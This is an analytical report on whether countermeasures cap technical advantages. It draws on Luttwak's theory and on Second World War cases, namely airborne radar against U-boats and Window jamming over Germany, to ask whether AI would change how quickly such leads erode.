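# How quickly countermeasures erode a technical lead, and whether AI changes the pattern

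## What it means for countermeasures to cap an advantage

When one side in a contest gains a new capability, the other side usually looks for a way to counter it. Radar led to jamming, and spam led to spam filters. The capability then loses some of its effect, though how much and how soon vary widely.

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a large jump in what AI can do will bring a large jump in power to whoever has it. If opponents always adapt, the gain in power may be small or short-lived even when the gain in capability is large and lasting. The political scientist Alex Weisiger makes this case in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would bring real military gains to the country that built it. But he expects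 those gains to be smaller than a planner would predict without considering the enemy's response. If he is right, states have less reason for secrecy and haste, and less reason to attack a rival who is about to build it first. Eric Drexler's essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that present leads in AI "offer little assurance of future superiority". Other analysts think a first mover with AI might advance too quickly for any response to be effective.

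### The cycle and its timing

A *measure* is a new device, method or tactic that gives its user an advantage over an opponent. A *countermeasure* is a change by the opponent that reduces the measure's effect, whether or not it copies the measure. A *counter-countermeasure* is a change by the first side that restores some or all of the lost effect.

In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Weapons and Warfare's *The Magnetic Mine* reports that within sixteen days the Allies had brought in the Foxer, a noisemaker that ships towed behind them to set the torpedo off too early. The torpedo was the measure, the Foxer was the countermeasure, and a torpedo that could tell the noisemaker from the ship would have been a counter-countermeasure.

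For those sixteen days the Germans had a *lead*, which is how far and for how long one side has a capability that the other can neither match nor blunt. The *first mover* is the side that fields a capability before its opponents do. The opponent's response ends the lead. *Response time* runs from the first use of a measure until a countermeasure works at scale, and it has five stages: noticing that something has changed, diagnosing the cause, designing an answer, producing it in quantity, and deploying it to the people who need it.

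Any of the five steps can delay the rest. Noticing can be difficult because ships and aircraft go missing in war for many reasons, and the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, warn that organisations built around predictable routines may slow down or freeze when something surprises them. The Foxer came quickly because American engineers were working on an acoustic torpedo of their own and had already thought about how to defeat one, so much of the diagnosis and design was done before the Germans fired theirs. Other systems take a decade to produce. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses this example to argue that strategic defences might change too slowly to keep up with an adversary whose science AI had accelerated. The retired Australian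 general Mick Ryan, in *Adaptation War* (2025), finds that Western armed forces also take time to get from recognising a problem to identifying a solution, and more time to spread the solution.

While the opponent works on a countermeasure, the first side can prepare its next measure. The time it needs to bring out an effective one is its *renewal interval*. If this is shorter than the opponent's response time, a new lead begins before the old one ends. *The Quick and the Dead* (Clark, Crone and Patt, 2026), from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, bases a theory of military advantage on this comparison. It argues that improvements in weapons "frequently evaporate before they matter", but that an institution's ability to field the next change before the enemy has answered the last one can endure. AI would alter the comparison if it shortened one interval more than the other.

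Countermeasures seldom eliminate a measure's effect, and they have drawbacks for the side that uses them. *Residual advantage* is what remains of the effect after the opponent has adapted, including the drawbacks of adapting. For example, a ship that tows a noisemaker is safer from torpedoes, but its own sonar detects less.

### Three things a cap can limit

Saying that countermeasures "cap" an advantage can mean that they limit its size at any one moment, how long it lasts, or what the holder gains before it ends. A brief lead can be enough to win a war, so evidence that countermeasures limit how long a lead lasts does not show that they limit what the holder gains from it.

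Suppose two air forces, A and B, have 1,000 aircraft each, and each builds as many aircraft a month as it loses. A then fits a new missile that destroys an extra 100 of B's aircraft a month. B takes four months to field a jammer, which cancels the missile's effect completely. A's technical lead is now over, but A still has 1,000 aircraft and B has 600.

How much that difference matters depends on how the fighting continues. In the simplest standard model, Frederick Lanchester's square law, each side loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemy aircraft still firing, and the difference between the squares of the two forces stays constant. Since 1,000² − 600² = 800², A could fight B to the last aircraft and have 800 left, if neither side received reinforcements. Had B answered within one month, it would have kept 900 aircraft, and A would have lost about 564 aircraft in winning instead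 of 200. The model ignores B's option of keeping its aircraft on the ground until the jammer arrives. A would then have four months of uncontested airspace but destroy very little.

More generally, if a measure gains its user *e* per month until the response arrives at month *T*, and a residual *r* per month after that, the total gain by any later month *t* is *eT* + *r*(*t* − *T*). The missile gains 400 aircraft. A missile twice as deadly that B could counter in one month would gain 200. A modest improvement that gained only 20 aircraft a month, but that B left uncountered for three years, would gain 720.

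The German defeat of France in 1940 is the standard historical case of a short lead that delivered its full benefit. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would fall and sent their armour through the Ardennes forest. Weisiger points out that this was a large gamble, because French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had diagnosed the plan sooner and moved forces to meet it. They did not, and France asked for an armistice within six weeks. An answer to German armoured attack existed by July 1943, three years too late to help France. Soviet forces at Kursk, forewarned by their intelligence services, stopped such an attack that month with minefields and deep belts of antitank guns.

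### Luttwak's argument that success provokes its own end

The best-known general theory of why advantages fade comes from the American strategist Edward Luttwak's *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987, revised 2001). Luttwak separates the "linear" logic of ordinary life, in which more of a good thing is better, from the "paradoxical" logic of conflict. His simplest example is an army that can reach its objective by a broad, paved road or a narrow, rough one. The enemy expects the army to take the paved road because it is better, and defends it, so the rough road may be the better choice. On this account, surprise briefly suspends the paradoxical logic because the enemy is not reacting.

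Over time the paradox becomes a cycle, because the enemy concentrates on countering the weapons that hurt it. According to Hood (2020), in *The Logic of War and Peace*, Luttwak infers that a striking technical advance gives an advantage only briefly before opponents counter it, while less remarkable equipment stays modestly useful for longer because nobody bothers to defeat it. Highly specialised weapons do worst, because they cannot adjust when the opponent changes something fundamental. Luttwak sees the same pattern in whole campaigns. In a 2002 talk on his book, he described a conqueror who keeps winning until he reaches a "culminating point of success", after which neutral states take fright and turn against him, and his defeated enemies find new allies.

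Luttwak's most extreme examples involve no technical countermeasure. If somebody invented an antitank weapon that nothing could defeat, he said in the same talk, the effect would be "no more tanks", and the weapon would have nothing left to shoot at. This would limit the weapon's usefulness but hardly its owner's gains, since the enemy would have no tanks on the battlefield. His 1989 lecture *Strategy: A New Era?* treats nuclear weapons in a similar way. In the late 1950s the US Army planned to issue nuclear weapons down to the battalion, and the Soviet Union was cutting some 1.5 million men from its ground forces as it came to rely on nuclear rockets. Thirty years later strategic nuclear forces took a fifth or less of the nuclear powers' military spending, and both armies trained mainly for non-nuclear war. Yet nuclear weapons still deter, and Weisiger relies on that deterrence when he argues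 that military AI would not free a country from the threat of an enemy's nuclear arsenal.

Steven Postrel, who reviewed the book in Reason under the title *The Paradoxes of War*, objected that game theory identifies a point where such reversals stop. Each general can mix his choices so that neither would change his plan even if he knew the other's. An invented example shows how this limits an advantage. An unguarded good road delivers 100 units of fighting strength, an unguarded bad road delivers 60, a guarded road delivers nothing, and the defender can guard only one. The defender does best to guard the good road 62.5 per cent of the time, which leaves the attacker with 37.5 units on average whichever road he takes. If the good road's capacity doubles to 200, the defender guards it about 77 per cent of the time, and the attacker's average rises by 23 per cent to about 46. However much better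 the good road becomes, the average can never pass 60, the value of the bad one.

That ceiling holds only if the guard works. If guarding the good road stops only half the traffic, the attacker can take it every time and be sure of half its capacity, however large that is. Capping an advantage therefore takes an effective countermeasure as well as an opponent who wants one.

### When the response fails to come

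Luttwak wrote that a course of action will tend to evolve into its opposite unless some outside change in the participants' circumstances outweighs this logic. Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a monograph for the US Army War College, replies that such outside factors are always at work in war. In 1940 the Allies failed to attack German supply columns stuck in enormous traffic jams in the Ardennes. Towards the end of the Second World War Romania changed sides and joined the winners, whereas under Luttwak's theory neutrals and partners should move away from a power that has grown too successful. Echevarria adds that change is just as hard for opponents, who have their own traditions to overcome and other rivals to watch. Given his examples, Luttwak's logic is a fairly strong tendency rather than a law.

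Countermeasures tend to cap an advantage only when the opponent notices the measure, survives it and has the means to respond. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. An opponent who never learns the cause of his losses has no reason to change anything, which is why some advantages last only as long as their owner can hide them. France in 1940 did not survive long enough to respond.

Whether a defender can afford to respond depends partly on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on computer security, points out that a defender who invests nothing will lose ground whatever the balance is. The balance can also change. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models it as a ratio *R*, the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI divided by the effect of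 one more unit of the defender's. When *R* is below 1, the defender gains more from each unit than the attacker does. In the model, however, part of the attacker's AI works by eroding the defender's AI, and the more the defender has installed, the more there is to erode. So *R* can rise as the defender invests, and the defender's initial advantage can shrink. Defensive tools may also help attackers directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which attackers can use as readily as defenders.

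### Imitation

A lead can also end because the opponent acquires the same capability, which this report calls *imitation*. The historian Martin van Creveld, in *War and Technology* (2007), considers imitation almost unavoidable in war, because the enemy will eventually get hold of any weapon in use and copy it. According to an Air University article on the lessons of the 1991 Gulf War, states that could match the standard set by American forces would try to, and the rest, probably most of the world, would look for ways to defeat it.

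Imitation and countermeasures have different consequences. According to Clark and colleagues, the guided weapons of 1991 are now a baseline part of every armed force. Imitation ended the American monopoly without making guided bombs any less accurate, and more countries can now hit what they aim at. The Foxer, a countermeasure, reduced the danger from acoustic torpedoes but did not give the Allies a torpedo. Imitation and countermeasures often occur together. In Ukraine, both armies have drones and, according to Jönsson's *Anything you can do* (2025), both know how to counter them. Jönsson was writing about Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College, whose book *Innovation and Adaptation in War* argues that rivals copy or counter successful methods so quickly that an armed force may do better to stay flexible than to rely entirely on a large innovation.

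Copying can be slower than expected because it takes money and a suitable organisation as well as the device. By the late nineteenth century every major European power had railways and telegraphs. Clark and colleagues note that only Prussia had built an organisation that could use them to concentrate an army, and Prussia won the wars of German unification.

### Contests and unopposed gains

All of this assumes that someone has a reason to undo the result. Luttwak limited the argument to armed conflict, actual or possible, and held that ordinary logic governs commerce and the rest of civil life. Postrel thought that too narrow, since firms also set prices and choose technical standards with rivals' reactions in mind. The better test is whether anyone both wants to reverse a gain and is able to. No opponent can make a proven theorem false, and a cure for a hereditary disease keeps working however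 many people learn about it. If AI produces gains like these, the history of countermeasures gives no reason to expect those gains to fade.

Discoveries that nobody opposes can still affect a contest indirectly. In Hood's reading, Luttwak holds that the quantity and quality of weapons follow ordinary economic logic, and that when neither side acts strategically, the one with more resources usually wins. A country that grew much richer through such discoveries could spend some of the money on arms. Its opponents could try to counter those arms, but they would have no countermeasure against the wealth that paid for them.

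## Airborne radar against German U-boats, 1941 to 1945

During the Second World War, German submarines, called U-boats, tried to defeat Britain by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it. After the fall of France they sailed mainly from French ports on the Bay of Biscay, and from 1941 British aircraft patrolled the bay to catch them on the way out and back. The boats could not stay submerged for the whole crossing. At 6 knots, a standard U-boat could travel 14,000 miles on the surface but only 28 miles underwater on one battery charge, according to Timothy Walton's (2015) study of the scientists who advised Coastal Command, the branch of the Royal Air Force that flew the patrols. Each boat therefore had to surface to recharge its batteries with its diesel engines, and an aircraft could then find it.

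Radar let aircraft search at night and through cloud. Several times the Germans countered it and the Allies restored its effect. Both sides kept records from which these changes can be measured. The main wartime analysis is Sternhell and Thorndike's *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* (1946), a chapter of the US Navy Operations Evaluation Group's *Report No. 51*. McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990) reworked the figures using the war diary of Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats. The diary shows how many boats were in the bay, a number the Allies could only estimate during the war.

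### Why a receiver can outrange the radar it detects

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and detects the echoes. A pulse spreads as it travels, so the power reaching a target at distance *r* is proportional to 1/*r*². The echo also spreads on its way back, so the power returning to the radar is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. A warning receiver on the target needs only the outward pulse. Doubling a radar's range by raising its power alone therefore takes 16 times the power, which lets a receiver detect the radar from four times as far away. A U-boat that detects the radar first can dive, which in principle protects it completely.

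In return, McCue explains, the radar's designer knows the exact frequency of the echo and the direction it will come from, so he can exclude most of the background noise. The receiver's designer knows neither. To separate the signal from the noise, the Germans could use a heterodyne circuit, which was sensitive but gave off radio waves of its own, or a directional antenna, which had to be turned continually to cover the whole horizon.

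False alarms were also a problem. An aircrew lost little by investigating a false contact, but a U-boat that dived suddenly used battery power that took half an hour on the surface to replace. McCue estimates that in the winter of 1943–44 a boat crossing the bay could expect about seven warnings of aircraft that would never have found it for every warning of one that would have. A captain who dived at every warning would have spent an extra hour and a half on the surface recharging.

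### The searchlight and the Metox receiver

The first British sets worked on a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. By August 1941 Coastal Command suspected that U-boats were already detecting them, because aircraft without radar were sighting more boats than aircraft with it. To test this, Coastal Command had aircraft off Brest switch their radar off in alternate weeks that September. They made 3 contacts in 528 hours with radar off and 8 in 541 hours with it on. These were too few contacts to establish how much radar helped. If it had made no difference, chance would still have produced a split at least this favourable to radar about one time in eight. But there was no sign that radar was driving the boats away, and later intelligence confirmed that the Germans had no receivers at sea at the time.

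Radar alone could not guide an attack at night. A submarine's echo disappeared over the last mile, partly because the set could not switch from sending to receiving fast enough. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, solved this problem by mounting a searchlight under a Wellington bomber. From June 1942, aircraft with the Leigh Light attacked boats that had surfaced in the dark for safety.

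The Germans identified this measure quickly because they had taken a metre-wave radar set from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia that spring. They adapted an existing French receiver, called Metox after one of its makers. Boats were using it by September, and by the end of the year boats without a receiver were crossing with boats that had one. The response took between three and six months. In September 1942 aircraft made 39 sightings for 70 crossings of the bay. In December they made 14 sightings for 108 crossings, though they flew only about a sixth less.

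Metox looks like the obvious cause, but Sternhell and Thorndike doubted it because of figures from Trinidad, where other aircraft were hunting U-boats at the same time. They compared search rates, meaning the number of square miles an aircraft would have to search perfectly each hour to find as many boats as it actually found:

search rate = sightings ÷ (boats per square mile × flying hours)

Between August 1942 and January 1943, aircraft using radar off Trinidad had an average effective search rate of 241 square miles an hour, against 127 for aircraft without it. If the Metox receiver had been reliably warning U-boats, radar should have had no such advantage. Aircraft with radar did much better from September to November, but in December and January, when Metox was most widespread, the two groups did about equally well. Those two months include only four radar contacts, too few to show whether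 Metox had removed the advantage.

Sternhell and Thorndike suggested that Metox's main effect was psychological. In their account, fear of the Leigh Light had driven U-boats to surface by day, although night was still safer because few aircraft carried the light. Metox gave captains the confidence to surface at night again. Dönitz's records support part of this account, since they show that on 17 June 1942 he ordered U-boats to surface by day.

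McCue tested the claim with a model based on the ranges of the equipment, the hours of daylight and the time that boats spent on the surface. In the model, the arrival of Metox cuts the aircraft's search rate from 146 square miles an hour in September 1942 to 64 in October. The actual rate, calculated from Dönitz's figures, fell from 213 to 61. The model matches the autumn well, and McCue concludes that Metox had a real effect in the bay. But the model's September figure is too low, so the change in tactics may have caused some of the fall.

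### Ten-centimetre radar and the slow German response

The Allies made radar effective again early in 1943 with sets that used a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, far too short for Metox to detect. Sightings in the bay rose from 10 in January to 98 in May, while flying hours rose by about 70 per cent.

Within weeks, Hartenstein, the captain of U-156, correctly identified the cause. *German Search Receivers and Radar*, a US Navy history based on decrypted U-boat messages, quotes his report of 7 March: "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." The German air force already had a radar of this kind. *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945* (Bauer, 2004) reports that a British bomber carrying a 10-centimetre radar for finding targets on land crashed near Rotterdam on 3 February. Less than three weeks before the crash, the German Air Ministry had declared its decision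 to end centimetre-wave research irrevocable. It reversed that decision, and a working group on the captured radar first met on 22 February.

Yet U-boat Command did not conclude until September that the Allies were using such radar against its boats. Sternhell and Thorndike date the capture to March and call the six-month delay unexplained; Bauer's earlier date makes it seven months. McCue cites a wartime suspicion that the air force and naval technical staffs were hardly speaking to each other. Designing, producing and deploying receivers for the new wavelength took roughly another half-year. Crude ones appeared in the autumn. Sternhell and Thorndike date the first really effective ones to April 1944, while the US Navy history dates a usable version to February. By either date, the response took at least a year, and the Germans spent about half of that on diagnosis after they had the evidence.

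In the meantime the navy pursued several wrong explanations:

- **Inaudible signals.** In March 1943 engineers added a visual indicator to Metox in case the new radar's pulses were outside the range of hearing. By coincidence some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean were using signals of that kind. The indicator detected them, and for about two months the engineers thought they had solved the problem.
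- **Infrared detectors.** Crews had reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft. The navy spent much of the summer on infrared, including a special paint for the boats that, according to McCue, made them easier to detect by radar. The British learned of the suspicion and planted false confirmation of it.
- **Emissions from Metox.** Tests showed that an aircraft could in principle detect the receiver from some 30 miles away, and a British prisoner claimed that Allied aircraft were homing on it. In August Dönitz banned Metox. Captains had to remove an essential part and lock it away. The Allies had in fact investigated homing on the receivers and given it up as impractical.

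Engineers then developed the Wanz and Borkum receivers, which gave off little or no radiation, but designed them for the old metre wavelengths. McCue also reports that an early receiver for the right band, tried in May, was so insensitive that it detected nothing, and the Germans took this as evidence that no radar was in use on that band.

Tactics could change faster than equipment. In April 1943 Dönitz ordered boats to cross the Bay of Biscay on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with anti-aircraft guns. Walton reports that the guns hit about half the aircraft that attacked through their fire and shot down about 11 per cent in July and August, when the fire was heaviest. But the Allies accepted that rate of loss in exchange for sinking submarines, and boats on the surface in daylight were easier to find. That summer Dönitz ordered the boats to stay submerged as much as possible.

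The table groups McCue's monthly figures by the equipment and tactics in use.

| Months | Main change | Flying hours | Sightings | Search rate (square miles per hour) | Submarines sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–Sept 1942 | Metre-wave radar with Leigh Light | 13,650 | 122 | 228 | 3 |
| Oct 1942–Jan 1943 | Metox | 15,230 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| Feb–March 1943 | First 10-cm radars | 9,000 | 74 | 99 | 2 |
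| April–July 1943 | 10-cm radar fully deployed; boats surface by day | 24,150 | 291 | 160 | 25 |
| Aug–Sept 1943 | Boats stay submerged; no 10-cm receiver | 15,000 | 28 | 33 | 7 |
| Oct 1943–Jan 1944 | Boats stay submerged; early 10-cm receivers | 24,000 | 56 | 32 | 6 |

The search rate fell by four-fifths in August 1943, before the Germans had any receiver that could detect the new radar, because they kept their boats submerged. This required no new equipment and worked at once. The table also shows that the value of a technical lead can depend only loosely on detection. Aircraft searched less effectively in the spring and summer of 1943 than in the summer of 1942, yet sank eight times as many submarines. They flew more, there were more boats to find, and attacks had become deadlier, mainly because Coastal Command's scientists had made depth charges explode nearer the surface.

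McCue removed the yearly cycle and found that the remaining ups and downs still followed the introduction of new devices and tactics. Some of the variation could have been seasonal, since the British tended to introduce new equipment in spring and the Germans in autumn, but length of day explained only 14 per cent of it. He also estimated that an innovation by either side lost its effect within one to two months, on average. That average is based on two British radars and a handful of German responses, so it is a rough guide at best.

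### Naxos, and the radars that crews switched off

Naxos was the receiver that finally covered the 10-centimetre band. Early models were fragile. Each time the boat surfaced, a crewman carried the antenna on a stick up through the conning tower, and he had to bring it down again before the boat dived. U-625 lost its commander at sea after he had trouble removing the antenna during an emergency dive. Prisoners put the warning range of Naxos at 8 to 10 miles.

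Sternhell and Thorndike estimated the effect of Naxos from night flights over the bay between October 1943 and January 1944. They expected 149 contacts, based on the results of earlier months. Crews made 46 sightings, and another 65 probable U-boats appeared on the radar but disappeared before anyone saw them. The other 38 expected contacts never occurred. If Naxos caused the whole shortfall in sightings, it prevented 69 per cent of the sightings that aircraft would otherwise have made. This is an upper limit, because some sightings may have been missed for other reasons. One group of Liberator bombers without searchlights made only one sighting against 25 expected contacts, probably because its crews were inexperienced. Excluding that group lowers the figure to 64 per cent. Sternhell and Thorndike thought the reduction might be 25 to 50 per cent if daytime flights and other areas were included.

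McCue's model gives nearly the same result as the night flights. If an aircraft searches a strip *W* miles wide, and a U-boat can detect aircraft across a strip *V* miles wide and dives when it does, the aircraft's effective width falls to

*W*² ÷ √(*W*² + *V*²)

McCue takes *W* as 10 miles and *V* as 30, or 15 miles on each side of the boat. The effective width is then 3.2 miles, so 32 per cent of the sightings should remain, against 31 per cent in the data. The close match depends on the 15-mile range. With the 8 to 10 miles that prisoners reported, 45 to 53 per cent should remain. In either case, the radar would still keep a substantial part of its effect.

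Many Allied crews thought radar had no value left against U-boats that carried receivers. Vanishing contacts had worried them since 1942, before most of the German receivers were introduced. When intelligence reports about the Naxos receiver reached them in December 1943, several squadrons switched their radar off completely. By Sternhell and Thorndike's account, using it could only have brought those squadrons more contacts. By McCue's figures, crews searching at night with the unaided eye covered a strip about 1 mile wide, while crews using radar against Naxos still covered more than 3 miles. Because they overestimated the receiver, these squadrons lost more coverage by switching their radar off than they would have lost to Naxos by leaving it on.

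Other crews tried to disguise their approach. Some kept the radar sweeping normally after making contact, so that the U-boat's crew would not realise they had been found. An attachment called Vixen gradually lowered the radar's power as the aircraft closed in. It worked only if the aircraft made contact at 15 miles or more, which happened less than half the time, and it arrived too late to be used much.

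The Germans made the same mistake with their own radar. Many U-boats had sets that could warn of approaching aircraft, but captains were reluctant to switch them on because they feared the Allies would detect the transmissions. At the time, the Allies had too few suitable receivers for this to matter. According to the US Navy history, the captains' reluctance began to ease only in the spring of 1944.

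### Three-centimetre radar and the Schnorchel

The Allies next introduced radar on a wavelength of 3 centimetres, and this time the Germans anticipated it. In January 1944 they recovered a damaged set from a bomber lost over Berlin, assumed that aircraft would soon use the same wavelength against submarines, and started on a receiver before the new radar had achieved much at sea. The receiver, called Tunis, combined antennas for the 3- and 10-centimetre bands, and installation began in late spring. In Allied tests, captured examples detected an aircraft flying at 100 feet from about 15 miles away, and one above 1,000 feet from 40 miles or more.

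Tunis was probably the best of the German receivers, but it saw little use because the navy had found a way for boats to avoid surfacing. Early in 1944 Germany began fitting the Schnorchel, a tube that brought air to the diesel engines so that a boat could run them and recharge its batteries just below the surface, with only the head of the tube showing.

In trials, radar detected a Schnorchel from roughly a third or less of the distance at which it detected a surfaced boat, and often missed it among reflections from the waves. Sternhell and Thorndike put the loss of search rate in these trials at 75 to 95 per cent, even though the crews knew roughly where to look. In combat the loss was greater. Between November 1944 and March 1945 aircraft flew 19,360 hours over an area near the British Isles where U-boats were operating, and made 16 sightings and vanishing contacts at night. From this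 Sternhell and Thorndike calculated an effective search width of a tenth of a mile, about 1 per cent of the width against a surfaced boat. The figure assumes that boats used the Schnorchel a quarter of the time, but even if that assumption were far off, radar would still have had very little effect. Modifications to the radar did not solve the problem. In the last months of the war the Germans also coated 100 to 150 Schnorchels with material that absorbed radar waves.

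### What staying submerged cost

By 1945, the Germans had largely defeated airborne radar as a means of finding submarines. It still gave the Allies a large advantage, because the boats had to give up so much to avoid it. Before the Schnorchel, a boat that spent 21 hours on the surface could cross the bay in 42 hours. Reducing the surface time to 13 hours lengthened the crossing to 125, which left less time for sinking ships. The Schnorchel made submerged travel safer, but boats using it were still slow and had to work in restricted waters, where surface warships had a good chance of catching them. Sternhell and Thorndike describe the German response as a series of concessions that traded mobility and striking power for safety.

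McCue quantified this trade-off with a second model, which covers U-boats' repair, crossing, operations in the Atlantic and return. In the model, they sink 1,707 merchant ships between January 1942 and January 1944, compared with about 1,650 in reality. Without the Biscay patrol, the boats cross on the surface and sink about 145 more. If they obey an order for maximum submergence throughout, the total drops by 139 to 1,568, although McCue's text gives the difference as about 40. If they cross on the surface throughout despite the patrol, the total rises to 1,822. More boats are lost that way, but French ports had so little repair capacity that many boats that returned safely would have waited months to sail again.

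In the model, the Germans would have sunk only seven more ships if they had introduced the Naxos receiver in April 1943 instead of October. Refuelling made far more difference. Tanker submarines could keep a U-boat at sea for an extra month and spare it two crossings of the bay, and without them the model's total of ships sunk falls by 484. The Allies destroyed the tankers in 1943 with the help of codebreaking. These estimates assume that the other side does not react, which is a serious limitation in a contest like this one. If every U-boat had crossed on the surface, for example, the Allies would probably have sent more aircraft to the bay.

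McCue also calculates that the patrol used about 78,000 hours of labour, including maintenance, for each U-boat it sank, while building a U-boat took at least 250,000. He uses the campaign to argue against what he calls the "fallacy of the second-to-last move", the belief that an innovation is not worth making because the enemy will eventually counter it. Each Allied radar lost much of its effect, but the submarines that aircraft sank in the meantime were permanent losses, and the boats that escaped sank fewer ships.

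Germany's solution was the Type XXI, a submarine designed to operate underwater, with a streamlined hull and a high submerged speed. McCue's model suggests that such boats would have sunk about 250 more merchant ships if they had been available throughout 1942 and 1943. The navy took delivery of 119 Type XXIs, but only a few put to sea before the war ended.

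## Jamming air-defence radar over Germany and North Vietnam

Bombers could not escape radar by staying underwater, as U-boats could, so their crews tried to jam the defenders' radar. The share of aircraft that failed to return is a fair measure of their success, although losses also depended on the target, the route and the weather. Good records survive from two long contests: the British night offensive against Germany in 1943 and 1944, and the American bombing of North Vietnam between 1965 and 1972.

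### How foil strips hid a bomber

By 1942 Germany had divided its air defences into boxes, each with its own radars, guns and fighters. A ground controller tracked one bomber and one fighter and guided the fighter's pilot towards the bomber by radio. The pilot then closed in using a small airborne radar, the Lichtenstein. Radar also aimed many of the anti-aircraft guns.

Window was the British code name for strips of metallised paper that aircraft dropped in bundles. A strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its pulses strongly, so a bundle returns an echo much like an aircraft's. The strips lose forward speed almost at once and drift slowly down. Several hundred bombers each dropping a bundle a minute could therefore fill a radar screen with false echoes.

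One size of strip could affect both the Lichtenstein and the main ground radar, the Würzburg, because they used similar wavelengths. Britain confirmed this only in December 1942. According to the official Canadian air force history, a Wellington bomber posed as a straggler near Frankfurt so that its crew could record the radar signals of whatever fighter attacked. The fighter wounded four of the six crew, but the wireless operator sent the details home.

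### Why Britain held Window back

*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the official British history, says the Chiefs of Staff approved the use of Window, a radar-jamming foil, in April 1942 and then changed their minds. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had pointed out that the foil would jam radar in fighters as well as on the ground. If the Germans copied it, British night fighters would struggle to defend British cities.

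Window did not stay secret for long. Officials spread a rumour that its trials had failed, but it was already common gossip in the Royal Air Force and had inspired a cartoon in the Daily Mirror. An intelligence report in October 1942 stated that the Germans certainly understood the principle. The head of Fighter Command still objected to using Window, and Bomber Command did not press its case.

By June 1943 the Air Ministry thought Germany could send at most 75 to 100 long-range bombers against Britain on a single night, and could sustain only 10 to 15 a night. British raids were several times larger. The Air Staff attributed about 55 per cent of Bomber Command's combat losses to radar-guided fighters and guns, and expected Window to save 35 per cent. But the factories had been making too few strips in the wrong size, and the chiefs then decided to wait for the invasion of Sicily. On 15 July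 1943, about fifteen months after the first approval, Churchill took responsibility for using Window.

Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, calculated that from April to mid-July Window might have saved 230 British bombers, while German use of it might have saved 16 German ones. He assumed that Window would have kept preventing a third of British losses for three and a half months. When Bomber Command did use it, the benefit shrank in much less time.

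### Hamburg and the German reply

On 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg carrying Window, the radar-jamming foil. Searchlights swung about aimlessly and fighter controllers lost track of their targets. Twelve bombers, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return, compared with 6.1 per cent on the previous six heavy raids on the city. An Air Ministry note claimed that Window had saved 78 aircraft that night, but those percentages imply that it saved about 36.

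Bomber Command returned to Hamburg in force three times in the next nine days, and its loss rate rose to 2.2, 3.5 and then 4.0 per cent. Webster and Frankland credit Window with letting Bomber Command attack one city for long enough to devastate it. According to the Canadian history, British bombing killed about 45,000 civilians in July, up from 9,100 in June.

The Germans recognised what was happening on 25 July, during a raid on Essen. Two nights later their controllers tried a new method. They broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole formation, instead of guiding one fighter to one bomber, and pilots looked for bombers by eye. Foil could hide a single aircraft, but not the general direction of several hundred. Single-engined fighters without radar had also been hunting freely over the target cities since 3 July, in a trial led by a former bomber pilot, Hajo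 Herrmann. Part of the German response therefore existed before the foil was used, as with the Allied noisemaker against acoustic torpedoes.

The table gives losses on major raids from Webster and Frankland's figures. It leaves out aircraft that crashed after reaching England.

| Raids | Sorties | Missing | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March–July 1943, before Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
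| Hamburg, 24 July–2 August | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |
| Berlin, 23 August–3 September | 1,669 | 123 | 7.4% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July to mid-November | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% |
| Berlin and other cities, 18 November 1943–31 March 1944 | 20,224 | 1,047 | 5.2% |

Some accounts give the losses on the three Berlin raids as 125 aircraft in 1,669 sorties. Webster and Frankland reject the figure of 125 and count 123 missing, with 56, 47 and 20 lost on the three nights. They put the total sorties at 1,719, but the forces they list for each night add up to 1,669. Depending on which figures are right, the loss rate was between 7.2 and 7.5 per cent. Another 11 aircraft came back but were beyond repair, which brings Webster and Frankland's total to 134.

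Berlin was much farther inland than Hamburg, which gave fighters more time to attack, so a fairer comparison is with two raids on Berlin in March 1943, before Window. The Canadian history puts losses on those raids at about 2.3 and 6.4 per cent. So within five weeks of Window's first use, German defences were doing at least as well over Berlin as they had before Window. On the first of the August raids, the running commentary named Berlin as the probable target more than an hour before the attack was due to start. Night fighters shot down at least 80 of the 123 missing bombers.

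Window was still useful. Losses fell among the heavy bombers and rose only among the Mosquitoes, fast light bombers that flew outside the main formation, where the foil did not protect them. Bomber Command lost about 105 fewer aircraft, or 13 per cent, than it would have if the Ruhr campaign's loss rate had continued until mid-November. But the loss rate had been rising and had reached 5.4 per cent by June. Compared with that rate, the reduction was about 225 aircraft, or 24 per cent. Some of the reduction must be due to easier targets, since few cities had as many guns as those of the Ruhr. Even a 24 per cent reduction was well short of the one-third that the Air Staff had expected.

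### Feints, false orders and new wavelengths

Under the new German system, one controller sometimes directed nearly the whole night-fighter force. If he misjudged the target, most of the fighters went to the wrong city. Bomber Command tried to mislead him by sending small groups of Mosquitoes to drop marker flares over cities it did not plan to attack, and by sending the main force along indirect routes. One night in early 1944, controllers sent most of their fighters to Berlin to meet a few Mosquitoes while 358 heavy bombers attacked Stettin.

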